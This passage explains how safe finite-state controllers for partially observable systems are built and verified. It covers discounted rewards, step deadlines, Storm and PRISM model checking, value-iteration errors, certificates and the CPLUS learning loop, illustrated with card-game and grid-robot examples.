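This gap weakens the guarantee that the search will succeed. Chakraborty and colleagues prove a completeness theorem, which guarantees that their learning algorithm ends with a verified controller if the planner follows a regular policy whose score exceeds $\alpha+\varepsilon$ at the $\lambda$ from Proposition 1. Without such a $\lambda$, a high score does not guarantee success. The guarantee still holds if the planner's policy is regular and safe with probability above $\alpha$, but a user can't tell that from the score.

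The choice of $\lambda$ does not affect the correctness of an accepted controller, because the model checker computes the undiscounted probability of failure in the product chain. It would compute a safe probability of 0 for a controller that takes the left door and reject it. The search would then fail, even though a controller with a safe probability of 0.85 exists. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they did not work out the $\varepsilon$ that $\lambda=0.95$ implies for each example, and that tasks with longer horizons may be more sensitive to the choice.

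### Exact rewards without ordinary discounting

A reward can express the safety goal exactly if the planner maximises a long-run average instead of a discounted sum. The planner receives a reward of 1 for every step outside the bad states, and the reward is averaged over the first $N$ steps as $N$ grows. A safe run averages 1. A run that enters a bad state at step 45 and stays there averages $45/N$, which goes to 0. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* that the expected average equals the probability of staying safe for every policy, including policies that depend on the whole history. Their proof is for fully observable systems, but the result also holds for POMDPs, because a POMDP policy is a history-dependent policy that ignores the hidden part of the history.

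Online planners can't easily use this reward because they look ahead a limited number of steps, and over the first 44 steps a run that is certain to fail earns the same reward as a safe one. Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) show in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that a learner can approach the best long-run average by approximately solving a sequence of discounted problems. As Palasamudram and colleagues explain, the discount factors in that sequence approach 1, so the planner again needs to look far ahead.

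Another exact method discounts only in the states where the violation occurs, so a violation at step 45 has the same cost as one at step 1. *RECREG* (2026) proves that a policy that minimises expected cost under this rule is as safe as possible. But future costs are not discounted before a violation, so there is no step after which a planner can safely ignore the future.

### Turning a target into a safety goal with a deadline

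A goal of reaching a target needs one more translation step. A finite path into a bad state proves failure, and a finite set of such paths can show that a controller misses its safety threshold. But no finite path proves that a run will never reach its target, because the run might still get there later. Chakraborty and colleagues therefore require the run to reach the target within $H$ steps, a deadline like the limit on draws in the card game.

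The modified model keeps a step counter as part of its state. A run that reaches the target moves to a harmless final state, and a run that hasn't reached it when the counter reaches $H$ moves to a bad one. Avoiding the bad state forever is then equivalent to reaching the target within $H$ steps. For a reach-avoid goal, the original bad states also stay bad.

A controller that reaches the target within $H$ steps with probability above $\alpha$ also reaches it eventually with probability above $\alpha$. So any controller that the model checker accepts for the bounded goal also meets the unbounded goal.

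The reverse is false. The four-node controller for the missing-card game wins with probability 1 given unlimited time, but misses a threshold of 0.95 if limited to five draws. For any fixed controller whose eventual success probability is strictly above $\alpha$, some $H$ is large enough to meet the threshold, but the user doesn't know in advance which. Chakraborty and colleagues used $H=100$ for robots navigating a hallway and twice the number of cards for the card games.

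The counter makes the model larger. The three-card game has 25 states without a deadline and 76 with one, and the five-card game has 61 without and 306 with. The version without a deadline instead forces a guess with probability 0.05 at each step. A controller that makes full use of the deadline may also have to count steps, which requires memory nodes.

If missing the deadline is the only way to fail, every failure happens at step $H$ and has the same weight $\lambda^H$, so the score ranks all policies correctly, whatever $\lambda$ is. But the differences in score can be tiny. With $H=100$ and $\lambda=0.95$, a policy that always misses the deadline scores 0.994 and a perfect one scores 1. DESPOT's penalty on large policies can easily outweigh this difference.

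With a reach-avoid goal, the discounted score can rank policies in the wrong order. Suppose a robot can cross a road at once, reaching its target with probability 0.9 and crashing otherwise, or wait on the near side until the deadline at step 100. Crossing scores 0.905 and waiting scores 0.994, because discounting nearly removes the penalty for missing such a late deadline. The planner therefore chooses to wait, and the robot never reaches its target.

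A deadline also makes it possible to choose $\lambda$ properly. If every failure happens by step $H$, then for every policy

$$0\ \le\ S_\lambda(\sigma)-P^\sigma(\text{safe})=\sum_{k\le H}(1-\lambda^k)\,P^\sigma(T=k)\ \le\ 1-\lambda^H.$$

Any $\lambda$ of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^{1/H}$ therefore makes the first statement of Proposition 1 true for all policies. For $H=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this threshold is about 0.9999. At $\lambda=0.95$ the bound on the error is 0.994, which rules out almost nothing. The user can also drop the discount and let the planner look ahead to the deadline. In the road example, crossing then scores 0.9 and waiting scores 0, but every simulated run that neither arrives nor crashes must continue until the deadline.

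## How Storm and PRISM check a proposed controller

Checking a finished controller is usually fast and doesn't involve the planner. It is harder to explain why a controller was rejected and to judge how far to trust the computed value.

### From a model file to a finite chain

The checker needs a model file and a property. Storm, which reached version 1.13.0 in May 2026, reads several model formats, including the PRISM modelling language, the exchange format JANI and explicit lists of transitions. Chakraborty and colleagues wrote their POMDPs in the PRISM language, used Storm to convert them to a format that lists every transition, and built a simulator on the converted files for the planner DESPOT to call. The planner and the checker therefore use the same probabilities, so an error in the file affects both.

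The property is a short formula. For `P=? [F "bad"]`, the model checker computes the probability of eventually reaching a state labelled "bad" (F stands for "finally"). `P>0.8 [G !"bad"]` is true if the probability of avoiding such states forever (G for "globally") is above 0.8. In a model with open choices, the first query needs Pmin or Pmax, as Storm's documentation explains, because the probability depends on how the choices are made. A fixed controller leaves no choices open, so the query doesn't need Pmin or Pmax.

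The product chain starts in $(s_0,n_0)$ and moves between pairs of POMDP state and memory node with probability

$$P^{F}\bigl((s,n),(s',n')\bigr)=\begin{cases}P\bigl(s,\gamma(n,O(s)),s'\bigr)&\text{if } n'=\delta(n,O(s)),\\[2pt] 0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The memory update adds no randomness, so a pair has no more successors than the POMDP state has under the chosen action.

The chain includes the hidden state $s$, although the controller never sees it. This is valid because the checker doesn't choose actions. Since $s$ is in the chain, the check doesn't need beliefs, so a POMDP with infinitely many reachable beliefs, such as the duplicate-card game, still gives a finite product chain.

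The chain has at most $|S|\times|N|$ states, and the checker needs only those reachable from the start. For the four-node card controller, these are 22 of the 36 pairs: the start, six pairs after the first draw, twelve after later draws, and the winning state with each of three memory nodes. The largest controller in Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments had 356 nodes for a POMDP with 197 states, so its product chain had at most 70,132 states, which is small for a model checker. Han, Katoen and Damman's *Counterexample Generation in Probabilistic Model Checking* (2009) describes checking models with millions of states as "rather fast".

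### Graph searches, then equations

The checker first runs two searches that depend only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities, so rounding cannot affect the results. The first search works backward from the bad pairs to find every pair with a path to one. All other pairs have a risk of exactly 0. The second search finds the pairs that cannot reach a risk-free pair without passing through a bad one, and their risk is exactly 1.

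This is already enough for the four-node card controller. No reachable pair contains the losing state, so the risk is 0. Every reachable pair has a path to the winning state and the chain is finite, so the player wins with probability 1.

Each remaining pair $v$ gets an unknown $x_v$, its risk of ever reaching a bad pair, and one equation:

$$x_v=\sum_w P^F(v,w)\,x_w,$$

with $x_w=1$ for bad pairs and $x_w=0$ for the risk-free pairs from the first search. The zeros matter. A harmless state that loops forever would otherwise have the equation $x=x$, which any number solves. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, point out that setting every value to 1 always solves the unrestricted equations, and that the true probabilities are the smallest solution. (Krishnendu Chatterjee also co-wrote the card-game paper, with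 a different team.) Once the risk-free pairs have the value 0, the solution is unique.

Gaussian elimination solves the system directly. For large chains, tools usually use value iteration, which starts from 0 and repeatedly replaces each value with the weighted average of its successors' values. After $n$ rounds, $x_v$ is the probability of reaching a bad pair within $n$ steps. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* lists seven methods for solving a Markov chain's equations, all iterative.

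### The card game with a limit on draws

The equations become nontrivial when the controller must guess after $k$ draws. For $k=2$, the four-node table needs three changes. In the node "seen 1", a second card 1 now leads to "guess 2" instead of another draw. Similarly, the controller guesses 3 after two 2s and 1 after two 3s.

The product chain has twelve pairs after the second draw, and the run reaches each with probability $\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac1{12}$. In nine of them the guess is right. The other three are:

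- card 3 is missing, and the player draws 1 twice and guesses 2;
- card 1 is missing, and she draws 2 twice and guesses 3;
- card 2 is missing, and she draws 3 twice and guesses 1.

The calculation works backwards from these three pairs, which have a risk of 1. Each pair has one predecessor after the first draw, and that predecessor has a risk of 1/2. The run reaches each predecessor with probability 1/6, so the risk at the start is $3\cdot\tfrac16\cdot\tfrac12=\tfrac14$.

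For any $k$, the failures consist of three paths with probability $\tfrac13(\tfrac12)^k$ each, which add up to the $2^{-k}$ found earlier. The controller needs $3k-2$ nodes, because it has to remember which card it has seen and how often. The last column shows how many failing paths are needed to refute "success with probability above 0.8":

| Draws $k$ | Memory nodes | Pairs, at most | Success probability | Paths needed |
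|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 36 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 63 | 0.875 | none, accepted |
| 4 | 10 | 90 | 0.9375 | none, accepted |

Chakraborty and colleagues' version of the game allows six steps. Storm's own search found a success probability of 0.97, which matches the formula for five draws and a guess ($1-2^{-5}\approx0.969$).

### Counterexamples as the most probable paths

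When a controller fails the check, the equations give its risk but not the reason for it. In ordinary model checking, a single run into a bad state refutes the claim that the system never enters one. A probability threshold allows some bad runs, so one is usually not enough. To refute "safe with probability above 0.8", the checker needs a set of failing paths with a total probability above 0.2. In the card game with $k=2$, two of the three failing paths add up to only 1/6, or about 0.167, so the counterexample needs all three. *Counterexample Generation for Discrete-Time Markov Models* (Ábrahám, Becker and colleagues, 2014) explains that model checking does not produce such sets as a by-product, so finding them takes a dedicated algorithm.

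Han and colleagues, extending a 2007 conference paper by Han and Katoen, turn the task into a route-finding problem:

1. Add an end state and redirect every bad state to it, so that each failing path stops at its first failure.
2. Give every transition with probability $p$ the length $-\log p$.
3. Find the shortest path from the start to the end state, then the second shortest, and so on, until the probabilities add up to more than the allowance.

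Logarithms turn the product of probabilities along a path into a sum of lengths, so the shortest path is the most probable one. A standard route-finding algorithm such as Dijkstra's finds it. In the card game, with logarithms to base 2, each failing path has length $\log_2 6+\log_2 2\approx3.585$, which corresponds to a probability of $2^{-3.585}\approx1/12$.

Taking the most probable paths first also gives the smallest counterexample, because no set of $k$ paths has a higher total probability than the $k$ most probable ones. Han and colleagues give an example with five failing paths of probability 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.12 and 0.09. The first three total 0.55, which is enough to refute "risk at most 0.5".

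Nobody knows in advance how many paths the set will need, so the algorithm must be able to produce another whenever one is needed. Han and colleagues recommend a recursive method by Víctor Jiménez and Andrés Marzal, and Chakraborty and colleagues write that Storm uses it. They also write that Storm's search stops once the total exceeds $\alpha$, but by their own definition the limit is $1-\alpha$, which equals $\alpha$ only at $\alpha=0.5$.

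A bound on the number of steps requires a different algorithm, because the most probable path may exceed the bound. Han and colleagues adapt the recursive method by indexing every path by its number of steps. Chakraborty and colleagues don't need this, since they build a step counter into the POMDP's states.

The main weakness of using a set of paths as a counterexample is its size. For a machine that fails with probability 0.001 at every step, refuting "safe with probability above 0.5" takes 693 paths, one for each step at which the first failure can occur, since $1-0.999^{692}$ is still just below 0.5. At a failure rate of one in a million it takes 693,147. All of these paths fail for the same reason. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) notes that such sets are generally very large and often infinite, with many paths that are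 very improbable and many that are nearly identical.

Han and colleagues found that counterexamples for a leader election protocol can grow doubly exponentially with parameters such as the number of processes. They propose representing counterexamples compactly as regular expressions. For the failing machine, the expression "work any number of times, then fail" covers every path. They can compute the probability of such an expression exactly if the transition probabilities are rational.

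### When the risk equals the limit

Han and colleagues prove that a finite counterexample always exists when a chain violates "the risk is at most $p$". The probabilities of the failing paths add up to the risk, which is greater than $p$, so the sum over finitely many of them already exceeds $p$. Threshold-safety, however, requires a risk strictly below $1-\alpha$, so a controller with a risk of exactly $1-\alpha$ also violates it. The argument doesn't apply to that controller, because its risk doesn't exceed the threshold.

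Suppose a state repeats with probability 1/2 and moves to a bad state or a good state with probability 1/4 each. By symmetry, the run ends badly with probability 1/2, so the system violates a requirement to be safe with probability above 0.5. The failing paths have probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, and the first twenty add up to 0.4999995. No finite set of them reaches 0.5, so a search that adds paths until the total reaches 0.5 will run forever. Han and colleagues mention this exception for strict bounds and illustrate it with a similar chain.

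Chakraborty and colleagues overlook this in their Lemma 3, which states that every violation of "safe with probability above $\alpha$" has a finite counterexample. They cite the 2007 paper for this claim, but the looping state shows that the lemma is false.

Their definition is also too strict, because it requires the paths to have a total probability of more than $1-\alpha$. The card game with one draw has a risk of exactly 0.5, which is also the threshold that Chakraborty and colleagues use for their card games. Its three failing paths have a total probability of 0.5, so no set of them exceeds the threshold. Elsewhere they require a total of "at least $1-\alpha$", which these three paths meet. This version is better because a policy that allows all the paths in such a set has a risk of at least $1-\alpha$ and so isn't safe enough, which is all their argument for refining the controller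 needs. But it does not help with the looping state.

A user can avoid the endless search by generating counterexamples against a slightly higher threshold. With 0.501 instead of 0.5, the paths for the looping state need a total probability above 0.499, and nine are enough. However, these paths prove only that the controller misses 0.501. A policy with a safety probability of 0.5005 might follow all nine, so following them no longer proves that a policy is unacceptable. Accepted controllers still meet the original threshold, because the checker tests them against it.

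### How value iteration can miss a risk of one half

Exact equality is rare in most models, but a wrong number can also lead to a wrong verdict. Value iteration usually stops when the values hardly change from one round to the next, but they can still be far from the correct values.

Another example is a state that stays put with probability $1-2\delta$ and moves to a bad or a good state with probability $\delta$ each, where $\delta=10^{-7}$. The true risk is again 0.5, but an average run takes five million steps to end. Value iteration starts from 0 and gives $x=10^{-7}$ after the first round. If it is set to stop when the absolute change is below $10^{-6}$, it stops here and reports a risk of one in ten million.

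Value iteration from 0 underestimates the probability of reaching a bad state, so it overestimates safety, and the tool may accept an unsafe controller. If the tool instead computes the probability of reaching a good target, the same underestimate means it may reject a good controller but, rounding aside, will not accept a bad one.

A relative rule stops when the change is less than one millionth of the current value. In this example it runs for about 912,000 rounds and stops at 0.083, which is closer to the true risk but still only a sixth of it.

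### Methods with a guaranteed error

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once starting from 0 and once from 1. The first sequence stays below the true value and the second above it, and the method stops when they are close enough together. In the example, the gap after $n$ rounds is $(1-2\delta)^n$, which takes about 69 million rounds to fall below $10^{-6}$. Accepting "safe with probability above 0.4" takes only about 8 million rounds, because the upper value just has to fall below 0.6. For "above 0.5", the lower value never reaches 0.5 and the upper one never falls below it, so the method alone never gives a verdict.

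Interval iteration also depends on the graph searches, because the upper value of a harmless looping state would stay at 1 if the checker had not already set it to 0.

Optimistic value iteration first runs only the lower sequence. It then adds a small amount to the result and tests whether the sum $u$ is an upper bound. If one more round of averaging raises no value in $u$, then $u$ is an upper bound. Otherwise the lower sequence continues. In the example, one round changes $u$ by $\delta(1-2u)$, which is positive for every $u$ below 0.5, so the test rejects every such $u$, including the one based on $10^{-7}$. The test succeeds after about 66 million rounds, when the lower value is within $10^{-6}$ of 0.5.

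Tim Quatmann and Joost-Pieter Katoen introduced sound value iteration in 2018, and Storm's developers list their paper among those that describe the tool's features. For each undecided state $v$, the method tracks the probability $x_n(v)$ of having failed within $n$ steps and the probability $y_n(v)$ of still being undecided. Let $m$ be the highest true risk of any undecided state. At the state with this risk, $m\le x_n+y_n m$, so $m\le x_n/(1-y_n)$. The largest value $u$ of this ratio over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on every undecided state's risk, and by similar reasoning the smallest value $\ell$ is a lower bound. The risk of $v$ then lies between $x_n(v)+y_n(v)\,\ell$ and $x_n(v)+y_n(v)\,u$.

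In the example, the single undecided state has a ratio of $\delta/2\delta=0.5$ after one round, so the two bounds coincide and the answer is exact. In larger models the ratios differ between states, so the method needs more rounds.

| Method, for $\delta=10^{-7}$ | Rounds | Reported risk |
|---|---|---|
| Value iteration, absolute change below $10^{-6}$ | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| Value iteration, relative change below $10^{-6}$ | about 912,000 | 0.083 |
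| Interval iteration, gap below $10^{-6}$ | about 69 million | 0.4999995 to 0.5000005 |
| Optimistic value iteration | about 66 million | 0.499999 to 0.5 |
| Sound value iteration | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exact solution of the equation | none | 1/2 |

These figures hold for exact arithmetic, but computers normally use floating-point numbers with about sixteen significant digits, which can't represent even the card game's 1/3 exactly. Chatterjee and colleagues note that rounding to the nearest number can break the guarantees of interval iteration. Rounding down in the lower sequence and up in the upper one restores the guarantees, though it can slow the method or prevent it from converging.

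Exact arithmetic with fractions avoids the problem altogether and can determine whether a risk equals the limit or is just below it. Storm's `--exact` flag enables it for supported models and properties, but the documentation warns that it can significantly increase the running time. The fractions can become very long during the computation. A product chain is a favourable case because the tool solves only one system of equations, whereas a model with open choices also requires a search over policies.

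### The default settings

The table below lists the documented defaults for both tools. The Storm column comes from *MinMaxEquationSolverSettings.cpp* in the version 1.11.1 source code and applies to models with open choices. Storm has separate settings for solving the equations of a Markov chain.

| Setting | PRISM | Storm |
|---|---|---|
| Method for models with choices | value iteration | "topological" |
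| Precision | $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Type of error | relative | relative, unless a flag selects absolute |
| Interval iteration | optional | optional |
| Sound and optimistic value iteration | not listed | optional |

A topological method solves the model's strongly connected components in reverse order, so each one can use the finished values of those after it.

In PRISM, the precision limits the change between rounds, not the error in the result. The default relative rule avoids the worst failure above. By default, PRISM also reports an error instead of a number if it has not converged after 10,000 rounds. The example with $\delta=10^{-7}$ would reach this limit.

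Less extreme cases can still produce a wrong answer without warning. Suppose two states pass the run back and forth with probability 0.999, and each state ends it in failure with probability 0.0005 and in success with probability 0.0005. The true risk is 0.5, but value iteration with PRISM's default stopping rule stops after about 6,900 rounds at 0.4995. The tool would then report a safety probability of 0.5005 and accept the controller for a threshold of 0.5004, although the true safety probability is 0.5. The error is about 500 times the rule's tolerance of $10^{-6}$, which a user might mistake for the accuracy of the result.

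Jacobi's method, one of the seven PRISM lists for chains, produces the same sequence of numbers here. It removes loops from a state to itself, so it would solve the one-state example immediately, but it doesn't remove loops through two states. Interval iteration would need about 14,500 rounds, so the user would first see an error message and have to raise the iteration limit.

Chakraborty and colleagues don't report any solver settings for their checks. Their thresholds are mostly far from the probabilities their controllers can achieve, so errors of this size would rarely change a verdict. When the computed probability is close to the threshold, a second run with exact arithmetic is a precaution that takes little effort.

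### Certificates that a second program can check

Model checkers are large programs, and Chatterjee and colleagues list four sources of error in them: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in external libraries. Their remedy is a certificate, which is a small piece of evidence for the result. A much simpler program can check the certificate without repeating the computation.

To certify that the risk is low, it is enough to give one number $x_v$ between 0 and 1 for each state of the chain. Bad states must have the value 1, and every other state must satisfy

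$$\sum_w P^F(v,w)\,x_w\ \le\ x_v.$$

If this holds everywhere, the true risk of every state $v$ is at most $x_v$, because the average of $x$ cannot rise as the chain runs. If the run stays in a bad state once it gets there, then for every $n$ the average after $n$ steps is at least the probability of having failed by then.

In the card game with two draws, the certificate assigns 1/4 to the start, 1/2 to three of the pairs after the first draw, and 1 to the losing state and the three pairs with a wrong guess. All other pairs have the value 0. A checker computes one weighted average for each of the 25 reachable pairs. For the slow example, the value 0.5 passes the test. The wrong answer of $10^{-7}$ fails because the weighted average of the successors is almost $2\times10^{-7}$.

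Certifying that the risk is high takes more than reversing the inequality, because a harmless state that loops forever could then be assigned a risk of 1. Its average would also be 1, so the test would pass. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a second number $r_v$ for each state, a whole number or infinity, which is an upper bound on the length of the shortest path to a bad state. It must be at least one more than the smallest $r$ among the state's successors, and a state may be assigned a positive risk only if its $r_v$ is finite. The looping state would need $r\ge r+1$, which only infinity satisfies, so its assigned risk must be 0. In the card game, the start has $r=3$.

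Accepting a controller requires only the first, simpler kind of certificate, an upper bound on the risk. The second kind supports a rejection and is more compact than a set of paths. Refuting a threshold of 0.5 takes 693 paths for the machine that fails with probability 0.001 per step, but the certificate for its working state is just two numbers, $x=1$ and $r=1$. The certificate doesn't show how the failures happen, so someone who wants to improve the controller still needs the paths.

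Chatterjee and colleagues proved in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that their certificates are sound, and they generated a formally verified checker from the proof. They also extended Storm to produce certificates. Exact algorithms do this with almost no extra computation. Interval iteration with ordinary rounding often fails to produce a valid certificate because tiny errors violate the inequalities. Directed rounding made it succeed significantly more often. The checker uses exact fractions, so it catches such errors. It also helped the team find bugs in their additions to Storm. They then used the method to certify the reference results of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, a standard collection of test models.

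Such a certificate applies to the explicit list of states and transitions that Storm builds from the model file. It would still be valid for that chain even if Storm had built the wrong chain or the file described the real system badly.

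## Building a controller from planner queries and counterexamples

Chakraborty and colleagues use the failing paths to improve the controller that produced them. Their framework, CPLUS (Counterexample-guided Policy Learning Using Sampling), treats the planner's policy as an unknown machine. It requests one action at a time from the planner, builds a finite controller that matches those actions, and checks it with Storm. If the controller fails the check, CPLUS searches the failing paths for a point where the controller and the planner give different actions, and builds a larger controller that accounts for the difference. It stops at the first controller that passes.

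### Learning a machine from its answers

CPLUS adapts L*, Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for reconstructing a finite automaton from answers to questions about it. *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (Koenders and Moerman, 2024) defines L* for Mealy machines, which have finitely many states and respond to each input symbol with one output symbol. A finite-state controller is a Mealy machine whose inputs are observations and whose outputs are actions.

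L* uses two kinds of query. An output query supplies a sequence of inputs and returns the outputs of the machine being learned. (It is also called a membership query, because Angluin's original version learned automata that only accept or reject a sequence.) An equivalence query supplies a complete proposed machine and returns either "correct" or an input sequence for which the proposed machine gives the wrong outputs.

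L* records the answers to output queries in a table whose rows and columns are labeled with input sequences. The entry in row $s$ and column $e$ holds the outputs that the machine gives while reading $e$, after it has already read $s$. If two sequences have identical rows, L* assumes that they lead to the same state. The upper rows represent the states found so far. The lower rows extend the sequence of each upper row by one input, which shows where the transitions go. The table is closed if every lower row is identical to some upper row, because then every transition leads to a known state. If a lower row matches no upper row, L* moves it to the upper part and adds its extensions below.

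Equivalence queries are the weak point in most applications, since no finite number of tests can prove that a proposal matches an unknown device on every input. Koenders and Moerman, for example, used randomised tests in their experiments. CPLUS avoids the problem because it only needs a controller that is safe enough, not one that equals the planner's policy, and Storm can decide whether any finite controller is safe enough.

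### From planner calls to a table

CPLUS starts with one upper row, for the empty sequence ε, and one column for each observation. To fill an entry, it needs the planner's action after each observation in the column's label. DESPOT takes a full history of actions and observations as input. Because the policy is deterministic, the actions in that history are the ones DESPOT returned earlier. The table already contains them, since every prefix of a row label is also a row label.

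This depends on the cache of stored answers, which ensures that the same history never gets two different actions.

Many observation sequences can never occur. CPLUS detects them by searching the POMDP's graph, which amounts to tracking the set of states the system could be in. If that set becomes empty, the history is impossible, and its entry is marked "x" for "don't care". CPLUS does not call the planner for these histories because there is no belief to plan from.

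Once the table $T$ is closed, the controller follows directly. Each distinct upper row is a node, and the row of ε is the start node. In the node for row $s$, on observation $z$, the action and the next node are

$$\gamma(\mathrm{row}(s),z)=T(s,z),\qquad \delta(\mathrm{row}(s),z)=\mathrm{row}(sz).$$

The table grows quickly with the number of observations. With $k$ upper rows and $|Z|$ observations, it has $1+k|Z|$ rows in total. One test model, a rover that collects rocks, has 66 observations, so even a one-node controller needs a table with 67 rows and 66 columns, or 4,422 entries. Many of these are "x", but Chakraborty and colleagues still name large observation sets as the main weakness that CPLUS inherits from L*.

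### A robot that sees only colours

The worked example is a robot on a grid four cells wide and three cells high. It starts at the left end of the middle row and sees only the colour of its cell. All four cells of the middle row are grey, and the cell above the right end is blue. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it is. The controller must keep the robot inside the grid and off certain bad cells forever with probability above 0.7.

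The first table has four rows:

| Row | Grey | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε (upper) | right | x | x |
| grey | right | x | x |
| white | x | x | x |
| blue | x | x | x |

At the start the robot can only see grey, and after moving right it sees grey again. The row for one grey matches the row for ε, and the rows that contain only "x" don't matter. So the first controller has a single node and always moves right.

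Storm rejects the controller because four successful moves in a row take the robot out of the grid on the right. This path alone has probability $0.9^4\approx0.656$, which is enough for a counterexample to "safe with probability above 0.7", since that requires unsafe paths with a total probability of only 0.3.

CPLUS now compares the controller with the planner along this path. After one, two and three greys, DESPOT also returns "right". After the fourth, it returns "up", because the robot has probably reached the right end. CPLUS uses only this first disagreement, because the rest of the path follows an action that the planner would not have taken, and the planner's policy doesn't cover that history.

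Storm supplies a counterexample as a set of paths with enough total probability, but L* needs as its counterexample a single input sequence on which the proposal is wrong. To get one, CPLUS goes through the paths until it finds a disagreement.

### Adding one column

The disagreement shows that the controller is wrong, but the cause may lie earlier on the path, where the table treated two different situations as one. In 1993, Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire published a way to find that place.

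Let $z_1\dots z_m$ be the observations up to the disagreement. For each position $i$, take the node that the controller has reached after $i$ observations, and let $s_i$ be the label of its row. Then find the planner's last action on the sequence $s_i z_{i+1}\dots z_m$. For $i=0$ this is the original sequence, so the planner's answer differs from the controller's. For $i=m-1$ it is an entry in the table, so the answer is the controller's own. Somewhere in between, the answer must change from one position to the next. For the robot it looks like this:

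| Position $i$ | Sequence | Planner's last action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | four greys | up |
| 1 | three greys | right |
| 2 | two greys | right |
| 3 | one grey | right |

The change comes between positions 0 and 1. The controller had treated "one grey seen" and "nothing seen" as the same node, but three more greys lead to "up" in one case and "right" in the other. CPLUS therefore adds the sequence "grey, grey, grey" as a new column, which separates the two rows.

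A binary search finds the change without testing every position. According to *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness* (2021), the number of queries is proportional to the length $m$ of a counterexample in Angluin's original L*, and to $\log m$ with binary search. For a path of 100 steps, that is about seven queries instead of about a hundred. The saving is smaller in CPLUS, because a query about a new sequence can take several DESPOT calls, one for each history that is not yet in the cache, and CPLUS has already called DESPOT along the path to find the disagreement.

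The method also simplifies the table. The original L* has to check that the table is consistent, meaning that any two identical upper rows have identical extensions. *Optimizing Automata Learning via Monads* (2017) explains that a single well-chosen suffix makes this check unnecessary and guarantees that the next proposal has more states than the last. The check is unnecessary because no two upper rows are ever identical.

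With the new column, the row for one grey is no longer identical to the row for ε, and CPLUS moves it up. Its extension is new as well, and so is the next. Without the white column, the rows that matter are these:

| Row | Grey | Blue | Grey, grey, grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | right | x | right, right, right |
| one grey | right | x | right, right, up |
| two greys | right | x | right, up, up |
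| three greys | up | x | up, up, up |
| four greys | up | down | up, up, up |

The resulting controller has four nodes, three of which were added at once from a single rejected path. It tries to go right three times, then goes up whenever it sees grey and down whenever it sees blue. It counts attempts rather than moves, because the robot can't see whether a move has succeeded. All three attempts succeed with probability $0.9^3=0.729$, and from the right end the robot can go back and forth between the grey and the blue cell forever. Since 0.729 is above 0.7, Storm accepts the controller.

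### What to do with impossible histories

The last two rows of the table differ slightly. Blue is impossible after three greys, because the robot has only tried to go right, but possible after four, once it has tried to go up. The published controller still combines the rows into one node by changing the "x" to "down". If "x" counted as a distinct output, the rows would stay separate and the controller would need five nodes to do the same job.

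Merging compatible rows gives smaller controllers, but compatibility, unlike the row equality used in L*, is not transitive. A row with an "x" in some column is compatible with a row that has "left" there and with a row that has "right", but those two rows are not compatible with each other. The result can therefore depend on which pair CPLUS merges first. A later column may also separate two rows that were compatible before it was added.

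Treating "x" as an output avoids this, and the machine to learn is still finite if the planner's policy is finite. The machine has to track the policy's current node and the set of states the system could be in, which gives at most $|N|\cdot2^{|S|}$ combinations for $|N|$ nodes and $|S|$ states. This can be far larger than $|N|$, so learning may take many more rounds than one would expect from the size of the planner's policy. A safe compromise is to keep "x" as an output during learning and merge nodes only at the end, before a final check.

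### Why finite controllers are enough

CPLUS can return only finite controllers. This restriction doesn't make any solvable problem unsolvable, because whenever a policy exceeds a safety threshold, some finite-state controller does too (Theorem 1 of Chakraborty and colleagues).

The published proof fails for the earlier example of a system with a possible hidden fault because its lower bound on the risk of a crash is wrong. The proof multiplies the transition probabilities along a path into a bad state, but leaves out the probability of being in the state where that path starts. It also limits the path's length to the number of states, which is too short for a policy with memory.

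Both gaps can be closed. Let $\sigma$ be the given policy, and let $r(h)$ be the probability that $\sigma$ still enters a bad state after the history $h$. Let $p$ be the smallest nonzero transition probability and $L=2^{|S|}$ the number of sets of states. The argument then has four steps:

1. As a safe run continues, $r(h)$ goes to 0 with probability 1. This is an instance of a standard result in probability theory, Lévy's zero-one law. For any small $\delta$ there is therefore a depth $d$ at which nearly all safe runs have $r(h)<\delta$.
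2. At such a history, ignore every state whose probability in the belief is below $\theta=\delta/p^L$. From the remaining states, $\sigma$ cannot enter a bad state within $L$ steps. Any path that did so would have a probability of at least $\theta p^L=\delta$, which is more than the whole remaining risk.
3. To be safe with certainty, a controller only has to track the set of states that are still possible, and there are at most $L$ such sets. The collection of sets from which it can hold out for $k$ steps shrinks as $k$ grows, and once it stops shrinking for one step, it never shrinks again. This happens within $L$ steps. So if the bad states are avoidable for $L$ steps, they are avoidable forever, with finite memory.
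4. The finite controller copies $\sigma$ for $d$ steps and then switches to the policy from step 3. The states it ignores add a risk of at most $|S|\,\theta$, which is as small as desired if $\delta$ is small enough.

The proof uses up part of the margin between the safety of $\sigma$ and the threshold $\alpha$, so the safety must be strictly above $\alpha$.

The construction is also far from practical. For a POMDP with ten states and $p=0.1$, $L$ is 1,024, and keeping the added risk below 0.01 requires a $\delta$ of about $10^{-1027}$. The depth $d$ at which $\sigma$ has so little risk left may be enormous, and copying $\sigma$ up to that depth can take a separate node for every history. In general, there is no computable limit on the controller's size, because otherwise a program could check all controllers up to that size and decide an undecidable problem.

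### What the loop guarantees

One of the two parts of Theorem 2 is correctness, which means that every controller CPLUS returns is safe with probability above $\alpha$. This follows immediately because CPLUS returns a controller only after it passes Storm's check, so the guarantee is exactly as strong as that check.

The other part is relative completeness, which means that CPLUS will find a solution under a condition on the planner. A policy is regular if some finite-state controller reproduces it exactly. If the planner's policy is regular and safe with probability above $\alpha$, CPLUS stops and returns a controller. (The published version states the second condition in terms of the discounted score, which brings in the gap in Proposition 1.)

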